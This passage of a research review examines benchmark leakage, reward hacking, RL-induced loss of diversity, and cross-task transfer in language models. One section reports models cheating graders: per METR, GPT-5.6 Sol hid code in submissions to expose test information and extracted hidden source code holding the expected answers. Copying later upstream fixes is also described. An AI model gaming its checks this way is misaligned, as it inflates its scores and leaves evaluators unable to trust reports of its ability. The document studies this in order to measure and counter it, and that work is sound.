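| Disguised projects | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Disguised projects, 300 tasks only | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| New requirements or code (DeepSWE) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
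| New requirements or code (DeepSWE) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

Gemini's fall is probably larger than it would have been on the full benchmark, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks that models seemed to remember best. The DeepSWE results have no control like the 110 new tasks, and an unusual requirement might trip up a model or person who had never seen the original.

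Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this work on a smaller scale, and an automatic judge found that K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on one. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included the four vocal ranges that the tests check, although the task gave none.

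That example is weaker evidence than it seems, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices. Another of Schaeffer and Räuker's observations is harder to explain innocently. When they edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept following the hidden rule. It had probably been exposed to the tests in some form, which would be a leak and not just training on similar tasks.

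Leaks can happen before any RL. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four base models, which have only been pre-trained. Given one question from the programming benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it, then wrote out the next four, including their solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Its average of 85.2% across 20 benchmarks was the best of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked example as wrong, it fell to 68.6% and last place, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked examples anyway.

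### Public scores against private ones

Another approach is to compare several models on a well-known test and on a private one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In PortBench, CAISI's private test, an agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench (private) |
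|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public benchmark and 16 points behind on the private one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern. Either both companies fitted their models to SWE-bench, or SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. CAISI's figures are consistent with both explanations.

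Vrdoljak and colleagues found a larger spread when they tested four models on 100 new tasks that engineers had written for projects they knew well. The models had all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. On the new tasks, 76 of which remain private, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 32% and 34%.

A harder test should lower every model's score, but difficulty alone shouldn't separate four models of equal ability. However, a tie near 72% on DeepSWE could hide real differences if the hardest quarter of its tasks were nearly impossible. DeepSWE also gives every model one simple tool and marks each task as passed or failed, whereas the new benchmark gives partial credit and lets models use their makers' own tool formats, which may suit some models better. The researchers work for Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers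 and so had an interest in promoting paid experts' work. They also kept tasks on which current models did badly, though this would, if anything, have reduced the leaders' advantage.

All of this evidence that fitting has inflated scores is circumstantial. None of these researchers could see what the companies had trained on, and nobody has published a comparison of two copies of a leading model, one trained with benchmark-like environments and one without. The drops of 6 to 16 points on changed tasks also leave most of each score intact, and are much smaller than the 50-point gap between GPT-5.2's results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-EVO. But the changed tasks keep SWE-bench's format of a clear description and hidden tests, so these experiments would not detect any advantage that a model gets from long practice with that format.

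### Winning points by cheating the grader

Reward hacking can also produce a high score without the skill it is meant to measure. In the example of four attempts, suppose the first three fail without cheating and the last copies the developers' own repair from a later version of the project. The copied patch passes, so that attempt gets the advantage of 1.73. This kind of trick also works on many tasks, whereas knowing how leap years work helps with very few, so training could reinforce the trick more often than the skill.

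Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One said that copying from later versions of a project and searching online for the solution were known problems. A founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. To prevent cheating, Vrdoljak and colleagues' benchmark hides later versions of each project and keeps the reference solution in a folder that the agent can't open. For 30 of the tasks, the engineers also wrote patches that cheat, for example by editing the tests, and checked that the grader rejected them.

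Strong models still find ways around such defences. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in some of its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

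METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, and the result depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

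According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the lowest estimate may be too low and the highest is almost certainly too high. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

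METR didn't investigate what caused the cheating. Training on graders that a model could fool is an obvious possible cause. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Barber and Denain had reported that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but METR's result suggests that this improvement doesn't hold for every new model.

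An agent can also pass the checks it sees without breaking any rules, yet write a program that does worse on other cases. *CAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on writing programs that solve engineering problems, mostly in fluid mechanics and related physics. The agents can test their programs on public cases, and the benchmark then scores the programs on held-out cases with different physical inputs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.2 on the public cases and 42.0 on the held-out cases. On the 22 tasks where its public score was perfect, it averaged 67.0 on the held-out cases. Those cases may be harder, but an engineer who trusted the public checks would have thought all 22 programs were finished.

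### Whether RL makes models single-minded

Sutskever's more whimsical idea was that RL itself makes models too narrowly focused. Researchers have found, relatedly, that RL tends to make a model's attempts at the same task less varied. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model solves more problems on the first try after RL but often solves fewer than before when given many tries.

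Training can raise a model's first-try success while lowering its chance of solving a problem in several tries. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 40% of the time before training, then always solve one and never the other afterwards. Its average first-try success would rise from 40% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem within eight tries would fall from about 98% to 50%, because it has settled on one approach and no longer tries others when that one fails.

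GRPO's comparison of attempts explains part of this narrowing. Suppose one correct method appears in 30% of a model's attempts and another in 3%. A group of four attempts will include the common method about 76% of the time and the rare one about 11% of the time. Training therefore usually rewards the common method but seldom the rare one, which can become less likely as the probability of other attempts rises. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model, a correct attempt is more likely to gain probability from training if it was already likely, and the gain is proportional to its starting probability.

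The narrowing can be fast and severe. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) trained two small models that read images as well as text, and variety dropped sharply within the first 20 training steps. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used RL to train a model to propose research ideas. Late in training, 119 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two common ideas, both simple to carry out.

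This gives Sutskever's idea a possible mechanism. When a user reports a second bug, the model needs a fix that differs from its first version of the code. If RL has left it strongly preferring one way to write the function, it may write the same thing again and restore the first bug. *RAGEN-2* (2026) examines a problem closer to what Sutskever called being unaware, in which agents that learn from their own attempts fall into template-like reasoning that may depend little on the task.

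The evidence on loops and regressions doesn't support this mechanism well. If a lack of variety caused loops, making Qwen3-8B's word choice more random should have reduced them, but Chen, Singh and colleagues found that it made loops slightly more common. Removing the record of a step, which has nothing to do with how RL trained the model, had a far larger effect. In Cuadron and Gupta's long chains, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 broke working tests about as often as Kimi K3 did, and nearly twice as often as Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, so we can infer little from which company trained a model. None of these studies tested the mechanism directly by counting loops and regressions in the same model before and after RL.

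The narrowing may also come from too much RL rather than RL itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* finds that success on new problems mostly levels off after the first few passes through the training tasks, while success on the training tasks keeps rising. Early training widened the range of problems the model could solve, but later training hid that gain. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that an added term in the training objective, which rewards the model for matching a broader spread of solutions, prevents the collapse. If so, developers could correct the narrowing without giving up RL.

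*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) treats a loss of variety in a model's reasoning after RL as a sign that it trained on a particular problem. If the method works on the leading models, outsiders could look for signs of training on benchmark-like tasks without seeing the training data.

### Broader environments

Training for a test is fine if the test represents work that people want done. A learner driver who practises hill starts for the driving test can do them afterwards. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model on thousands of realistic repairs gets a model that is good at repairs, and its high score is deserved.

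Training on such tasks can also help models with other kinds of work. *Tmax* (2026) trained small models on terminal tasks and improved their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gained no more than the margin of error. The 9-billion-parameter model also did better on other kinds of task and learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that the models it trained with RL improved across different fields.

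Companies are also moving beyond the SWE-bench format. Barber and Denain expected rapid growth in environments for office work, where a model files an expense report, builds a table from raw sales data or updates customer records. Their interviewees also wanted longer tasks and conversations with a simulated user. Coding environments were beginning to include the programs that engineers use to discuss and assign work. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine a chat program, a browser and a code editor, so that a request for a new feature can arrive by chat halfway through the task, a situation close to the one in Sutskever's story.

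A benchmark that covers more occupations doesn't necessarily test more kinds of difficulty. OpenAI's GDPval has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and human experts compare the model's work with a professional's. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons, but the tasks tend to be unusually specific. The same model resolved fewer than a quarter of the tasks in SWE-EVO, which come from a single occupation but take much more work. When a tax return and a slide deck both come with clear instructions and all the necessary documents, they may be more alike for a model than a small software fix and a new software release.

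The new environments also vary in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" builds buggy copies of websites with AI tools and that many of the results are useless. A model trained on such a copy could learn to handle the copy's bugs. Good tasks are expensive to make, but the computing needed to train on them costs even more. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task.

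Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, if all of it went on tasks. How much office work those tasks would cover depends heavily on whether practice on each one also helps with similar ones.

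## How far training on some tasks helps with others

Mathematics and code supply the most tasks for reinforcement learning (RL), while tasks involving negotiation, judgement or vague requests are scarce because a program can't easily grade them. According to the narrow-training explanation, models are poor at such work because they have had little practice at it. This explanation holds only if practice on one kind of task does little to improve performance on others.

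### Coverage and transfer

Coverage is the share of useful work that resembles something in the training tasks. Transfer is the gain on work outside training, as a fraction of the gain on work inside it. If training adds *G* points to a model's success rate on the kinds of work it covers, the average gain over all work is

average gain = *G* × (coverage + (1 − coverage) × transfer).

Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of tasks of each kind before training, and training raises this to 90% on the kinds it covers, so *G* is 60 percentage points. The table shows the model's average success rate across all work.

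| | Weak transfer (10%) | Strong transfer (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage (20% of work) | 47% | 80% |
| Broad coverage (90% of work) | 85% | 89% |

In all four cases, the model would score 90% on a benchmark that resembles its training tasks. Only the model with narrow coverage and weak transfer would badly disappoint its users, because it would do 43 points worse on the average job than on the benchmark. Either broader coverage or stronger transfer would close most of that gap.

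In the interview with Sutskever, Patel wondered whether pre-training works only because the data covers almost everything. If so, a model may do well without generalizing any better from pre-training than it does from RL.

The formula uses a single number for transfer, but transfer varies between pairs of tasks. It can also be negative, which means that training on one task makes the model worse at another.

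### From mathematics to other subjects

*When Domains Interact* (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model from Alibaba, on problems from one of four fields: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Whichever field it trained on, the model gained about 20 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless it had trained on those fields.

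If practice on puzzles helps with mathematics about as much as practice on mathematics does, the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from either. RL may instead have taught it to use what it already knew from pre-training, for example by working through a problem in steps. Gains of this kind are real, but a company can get them only once.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been through pre-training, while Google had already trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to follow instructions.

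| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after RL | Gemma-3-12B-IT, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Calling tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
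| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on 4. On 8 of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse, although both had trained on the same problems. So nobody could have predicted the effect of this training from the training tasks alone.

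The largest gains, on CoQA, are the hardest to interpret. The score depends on how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a model that learns to answer briefly can gain a lot without understanding the passage any better. The fall on IFEval matters more for practical work, because users expect a model to follow their instructions. Gemma's fall of 1.2 points could be chance, but Qwen's score fell 6.6 points. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming and mathematics, but its IFEval score fell a further 2.9 points.

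In other experiments, training on mathematics had small effects on other skills. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming after RL on mathematics. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), a model trained on mathematics kept its other skills better with RL than with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, but the model's gains outside mathematics were limited.

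The founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities. This is one seller's opinion, given without measurements. It fits the finding that practice in other fields barely improves performance on logic and puzzles, but Qwen's 12-point gain in planning is evidence against the founder's claim.

### Why the same practice helps one task and harms another

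Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model of how a language model answers. It first picks a strategy, such as algebra or trying every possibility, and then carries the strategy out. RL strengthens the strategies that worked on similar training problems and weakens the rest. The strengthened strategies keep their original proportions to one another. If the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, its success on a new problem after long training is

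success = (share of answers that used a strengthened strategy that suits the new problem) ÷ (share that used any strengthened strategy),

where both shares describe the model before training.

A model might try every possibility in 50% of its answers, use algebra in 30% and draw a diagram in 20%. If training strengthens the first two strategies equally, the effect on a new problem depends on which strategies that problem needs.

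| Strategies that solve the new problem | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra only | 30% | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |
| Algebra or a diagram | 50% | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |
| A diagram only | 20% | 0% |

The same training therefore helps a model on one problem and ruins its performance on another. The formula describes training taken to its limit, but developers stop earlier, so the strategies that training weakens become rarer without disappearing.

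To see whether strategies shift, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label the strategy in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that did not appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been new to the model, but others were probably rare. A strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of being absent from 16 answers.

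This account also suggests why training on well-defined tasks might harm work on vague ones. A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, so training on it never rewards asking a question. If asking is one of the strategies that such training weakens, a model could become less likely to ask a colleague questions even though no training task punished it for asking. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit the behavior of the agents in SWE-CoWork that didn't follow up when a colleague put them off.

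### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent that moves to a new environment has to cope with different tools and replies as well as different tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two older Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting task based on Minecraft (TextCraft), a household described in text (ALFWorld), and a small grid world (BabyAI).

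| Environment in which Qwen2.5-7B trained | Gain there (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five rows, the model gained 41.5 points where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere, so about 8% of the gain transferred. For the 3B model, the figure was about 7%. Transfer within an environment was far stronger. When Qwen2.5-7B trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

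The averages include some large effects in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised Qwen2.5-7B's WebShop score by 18.5 points. An untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box, while one trained in SearchQA picked out the important details. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent came to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

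They also describe an agent that trained in ALFWorld and then had to answer search questions. It sent almost the same query again and again, got the same replies and failed, while an agent with search practice kept making its queries more specific until it succeeded. This single case can't show how often narrow training leads to loops, but it does show that an agent can do well in one environment and get stuck in another where its habits don't work.

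Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that RL in one environment lowered a model's scores in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They first trained the model briefly on demonstrations from every environment except Sokoban, then ran RL in one environment at a time. The model's score rose by 20 to 61 points in the environment where it trained, but fell by about 2 to 8 points in each of the 12 tests in other environments.

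The same pair of environments gave opposite results in the two studies. After training in WebShop, Xi and colleagues' 3B model gained 10 points in ALFWorld, whereas Liu and colleagues' model lost 5. The starting models differed, and Liu and colleagues' had already seen ALFWorld demonstrations, so it may have had more ALFWorld skill to lose.

Training on Sokoban or SciWorld did the least harm to other skills, and training on ALFWorld did the most. Liu and colleagues point out that Sokoban and SciWorld make an agent read more text at each step than ALFWorld does and plan over slightly more steps. With only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking. They tested the effect of more text by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half of its attempts. After WebShop training with this extra text, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld,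 compared with 17.0% after training without it and 21.9% before RL. Most other scores stayed below their starting points even with the extra text.

Realism didn't predict transfer either, since an abstract puzzle preserved more skill than a simulated household did. Companies that build faithful copies of office software can't assume that the realism will make a model's skills carry over to other software.

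Changing only the harness loses much of the benefit of training. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on one set of tasks with the harness ZeroClaw, then tested it with two others. It gained 3.3 points with OpenClaw and 4.6 points with Codex. A copy trained on the same tasks with all three harnesses gained 9.5 and 20.3 points. Training with ZeroClaw alone therefore produced about a third of that copy's gain with OpenClaw and less than a quarter with Codex. Both copies also imitated successful runs before RL, so the figures don't measure the effect of RL alone.

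### The same problem on paper and in practice

The clearest case of a model doing well on an exam but badly at the corresponding job comes from Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. They started with planning problems whose best solution a computer can calculate, such as how much of each product to order when storage is limited. They then had a language model turn each problem into a simulated business that an agent runs through tools. An agent scores 1 for the best possible result and 0 for matching a simple default plan.

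Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 Alibaba model, received five kinds of problem in three forms. In the written form, it received the whole problem and gave one answer, and it could use Python for calculations. In the second, it received all the numbers but had to act step by step. In the third, it also had to find the numbers with its tools.

| Form of the problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 0.962 | 0.992 |
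| Acting, with all numbers given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Acting, and finding the numbers | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The model could solve the problems almost perfectly in written form, but that skill helped little when its decisions had lasting consequences. Trouble finding the numbers accounted for only 0.027 of the drop in performance. In one task, the model had 29 units to spend over seven periods but spent 27 in the first three, because it looked for the best purchase in each period separately. After reinforcement learning, it planned all seven periods together and got a perfect score.

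Shen and colleagues trained the model on three kinds of problem and tested it on eight others. It gained 0.56 on average on new examples of the three trained kinds, and slightly more, 0.63, on unfamiliar kinds that were also optimisation problems. It gained 0.24 on problems where the decisions had a different structure and 0.16 on those where the model had fewer chances to look things up. By the definition above, transfer was over 100% for the unfamiliar optimisation problems and about 43% and 29% for the other two groups.

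These figures are much higher than Xi and colleagues' 8%, partly because "unseen" means something different in each study. Shen and colleagues' environments all came from the same production process, which gives every agent similar tools and a similar kind of score. Xi and colleagues' environments came from separate projects with different rules and replies. Shen and colleagues' model is also newer and larger, which may have helped.

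On benchmarks from outside the training process, gains ranged from slight to large. The model's score rose by 2.8 points on a test of tool use and from 0.700 to 0.794 on travel planning. In a simulated year of running online shops, its average closing balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. That benchmark shares several authors with the training study, its shops resemble the stock-ordering problems, and each average covers only five runs.

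### Whether more environments help

If training in one environment mainly improves a model's performance in that environment, training in more environments should widen the range of tasks it can do. It might also help with tasks outside the training set, by making it harder for the model to succeed through habits that work in only one environment.

In *Agent-World* (2026), researchers increased the number of training environments in steps from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four tests of tool use, including database work and airline customer service, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments, and scores rose more slowly after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports the same pattern for three small Qwen3 models trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments, but its evidence for diminishing returns is weaker because the first step added 25 environments and the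 second only 10.

Higher coverage could explain both curves. With ten training environments, perhaps none resembles an airline's booking system, but with 500, several may. Once the training set includes something similar to every test, further environments add little. To show that transfer itself had improved, researchers would have to keep everything that resembles a booking system out of training, then check whether the airline score still rose.

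*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it trained models on programming and measured them on mathematics. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another trained on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The second copy did better at mathematics despite having fewer problems. But the artificial problems differed from the real ones in more than variety, so the comparison doesn't show that variety caused the improvement.

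Training in more than one environment does not always help. Xi and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B in BabyAI after TextCraft cut its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so the habit it learned in BabyAI hurt the model even though it had already trained in another environment.

### Adding environments or improving transfer

These measurements are relevant to the choice Patel put to Sutskever between adding more varied environments and finding a kind of training that carries over to other tasks by itself.

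The argument for adding environments is that it already works and needs no new idea. A company can find a valuable job that its models do badly, build environments for it and include them in the next training run. The models can become useful before the environments cover the whole economy. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that environments with different rules also teach an agent to adapt. Adding tasks to one environment makes an agent better in that environment, but an agent that keeps meeting new rules has to practise working them out.

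Shen and colleagues add that models can build the environments themselves, which cost a few cents each in their study. A copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B created tasks that were much too hard for it. On the largest ones, it scored 0.085 before training and 0.946 after. If the same procedure works for other kinds of work, the supply of environments could grow along with the models' abilities.

That condition is hard to meet because the procedure requires a computer to find the best solution in advance, which nobody can do for a difficult conversation with a client. For such work, a company would need human judges or a model that grades reliably, since a weak grader invites reward hacking. Training could not expand to cover tasks that no person or model can grade reliably.

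New training must also leave old skills intact, and the evidence that it does is fairly good. When Xi and colleagues trained a WebShop agent further in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. A model trained in five environments one after another performed comparably to one trained on all five together, though it lost more of its skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the others.

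How much work a company needs to cover in training depends on transfer, which is how much training on some tasks helps with others. To get half the gain of full coverage, the company would have to cover about 46% of all work if transfer is 8%, but only about 12% if transfer is 43%. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees advised building tasks that share skills, which amounts to choosing environments that transfer well.

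Evidence would count against this strategy if a company built ten times as many training environments and its models still started near the bottom on every new kind of work that people find no harder than the old kinds.

The other strategy depends on there being general skills a grader can reward, such as finding information or noticing that a plan has failed. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model practised proving theorems while looking things up in textbooks for itself. It then did better on research questions and on some tasks that require learning from a supplied text, where it gained 4.5 and 1.2 points in two categories. Models that had practised with fixed passages chosen for them did worse than the original model on the research questions. Practice at looking things up carried over better than practice with supplied passages,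 but every trained version got worse at carrying out set procedures.

Liu and colleagues' addition of irrelevant details is a second example of training for transfer. It costs little because it changes an existing environment instead of adding another. Gains of this size would not close the gap between benchmarks and practical work. The strategy would look mistaken if such methods kept yielding a few points on unfamiliar work while spending the same money on new environments yielded tens of points.

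Researchers could test both strategies at once by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, none involving negotiation, and measuring how much each copy improves at negotiation. If that improvement stayed near 8% of the copy's improvement on the kinds of task it was trained on, adding environments would only extend coverage. If the percentage rose with the number of environments, adding them would also improve transfer, and companies would not have to choose between the two strategies.

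## How people and models compare as learners

A company needs so many training environments because its models carry little over from one task to another. Sutskever's strongest claim in the interview was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Patel split the claim into two questions: why models need so many more examples than people do (a matter of sample efficiency), and why it is so hard to teach a model what one wants. A senior researcher trains a junior one by showing them code and explaining their own thinking, without setting a graded exercise for every step.

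### Sutskever's comparisons with people

Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, "but even more".

A good result is weaker evidence of general ability when it took more practice. Suppose a student's contest rating equals general ability plus 10 points for every tenfold increase in practice. Then 10,000 hours add 40 points and 100 hours add 20. If both students are rated 80, the first has a general ability of 40 and the second 60. By the same logic, a high contest score is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. Less practice would not have helped the first student, who would have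 had a lower rating and the same career, so training a model less on contests would not by itself make it better at ordinary work.

When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever replied that the student had the "it" factor, and that he had known someone like this when he was an undergraduate. That label doesn't explain the difference between the students.

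The second comparison, which Sutskever credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that a teenager learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever saw a weakness in it, because evolution may have given us much of the ability that driving requires, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. He believed that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though children that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

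The ten hours also come after a long preparation. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has spent about 82,000 hours seeing, moving and judging distances, or some 8,000 hours for each hour of driving lessons. The lessons measure how quickly someone learns to drive when they can already do nearly everything else that driving requires. A fair comparison would be with how quickly a fully trained model learns to use a new tool.

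Sutskever's best argument avoids this problem because it concerns mathematics and programming. Evolution could explain why people are good at skills their ancestors needed, but people also learn reliably in fields that did not exist until recently. This suggested to him that people "might just have better machine learning, period". He accepted that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and code, but claimed that people are better at learning them.

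This argument doesn't rule out that inherited abilities help people learn. Mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and planning a route. People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and probably kept the ones they found easy to learn. School pupils spend a decade learning mathematics with teachers, so it's hard to judge how fast they learn without counting hours or exercises, which Sutskever did not do. A better test would measure how much experience people and models each need to learn something new to both.

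### What a value function adds

Patel also asked how a teenager can improve at driving without an external teacher. Sutskever credited the value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going. Young drivers can immediately tell how badly they are driving, so they can correct themselves before anyone tests them.

He explained the idea with chess. A player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong and doesn't have to finish the game to find out. Basic reinforcement learning (RL) would give every move the score of the finished game. With a value function, the signal for each move can be

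signal = estimated chance of winning after the move − estimated chance before it.

Suppose a player has an even chance at the start, loses a piece on move 21 and loses the game on move 40. If a loss scores 0 and the average result is 0.5, the two methods give these signals:

| Moves | Estimated chance of winning | Signal from the final score | Signal from the value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | stays at 0.5 | −0.5 for each move | 0 |
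| 21 (loses the piece) | 0.5 → 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 22 to 40 | 0.1 → 0 | −0.5 for each move | −0.1 in total |

Training on the final score discourages 20 harmless moves as strongly as the blunder. The signals from the value function also add up to −0.5, but most of that falls on move 21. Sutskever gave a similar example from mathematics. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and then concludes that it is unpromising, it could get a signal about its decision to try that approach before producing a solution.

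He thought that value functions would make RL more efficient, but added that anything you can do with one "you can do without, just more slowly". In the chess example, harmless moves appear in wins as well as losses, so their signals average out over many games. But if a small mistake lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 45%, a learner with only final scores would need about 800 games with the mistake and 800 without it before the difference in win rates was twice its standard error. An accurate value function would show the drop after one move.

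In a simulator, those extra games cost only money. But a learner driver can't have 800 accidents, and an employee can't lose 800 clients, so a slower learner may never learn practical work. The value function may therefore matter more than Sutskever's concession suggests, at least for learning on the job.

A model also has to learn its value function. Patel mentioned an argument from the Chinese company DeepSeek that a model can take so many different paths through a problem that it's hard to learn what each intermediate point is worth. In programming, for example, a wrong idea is often followed by a correction. Sutskever called this argument a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expected companies to use value functions in the future, if they weren't doing so already. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time, which suggests that models were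 still poor at judging how well they were doing, at least for code.

Sutskever suspected that people learn well partly because evolution gave them emotions that guide learning. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. He resembles a model that passes exams and fails at practical work, but this is a single case told from memory. The emotion explanation also fits poorly with the argument from mathematics, because if evolution hard-coded the emotions that guide learning, people inherited part of their advantage.

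### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and competitions on general intelligence, designed a test that comes close to comparing people and models directly. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and in later levels players must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

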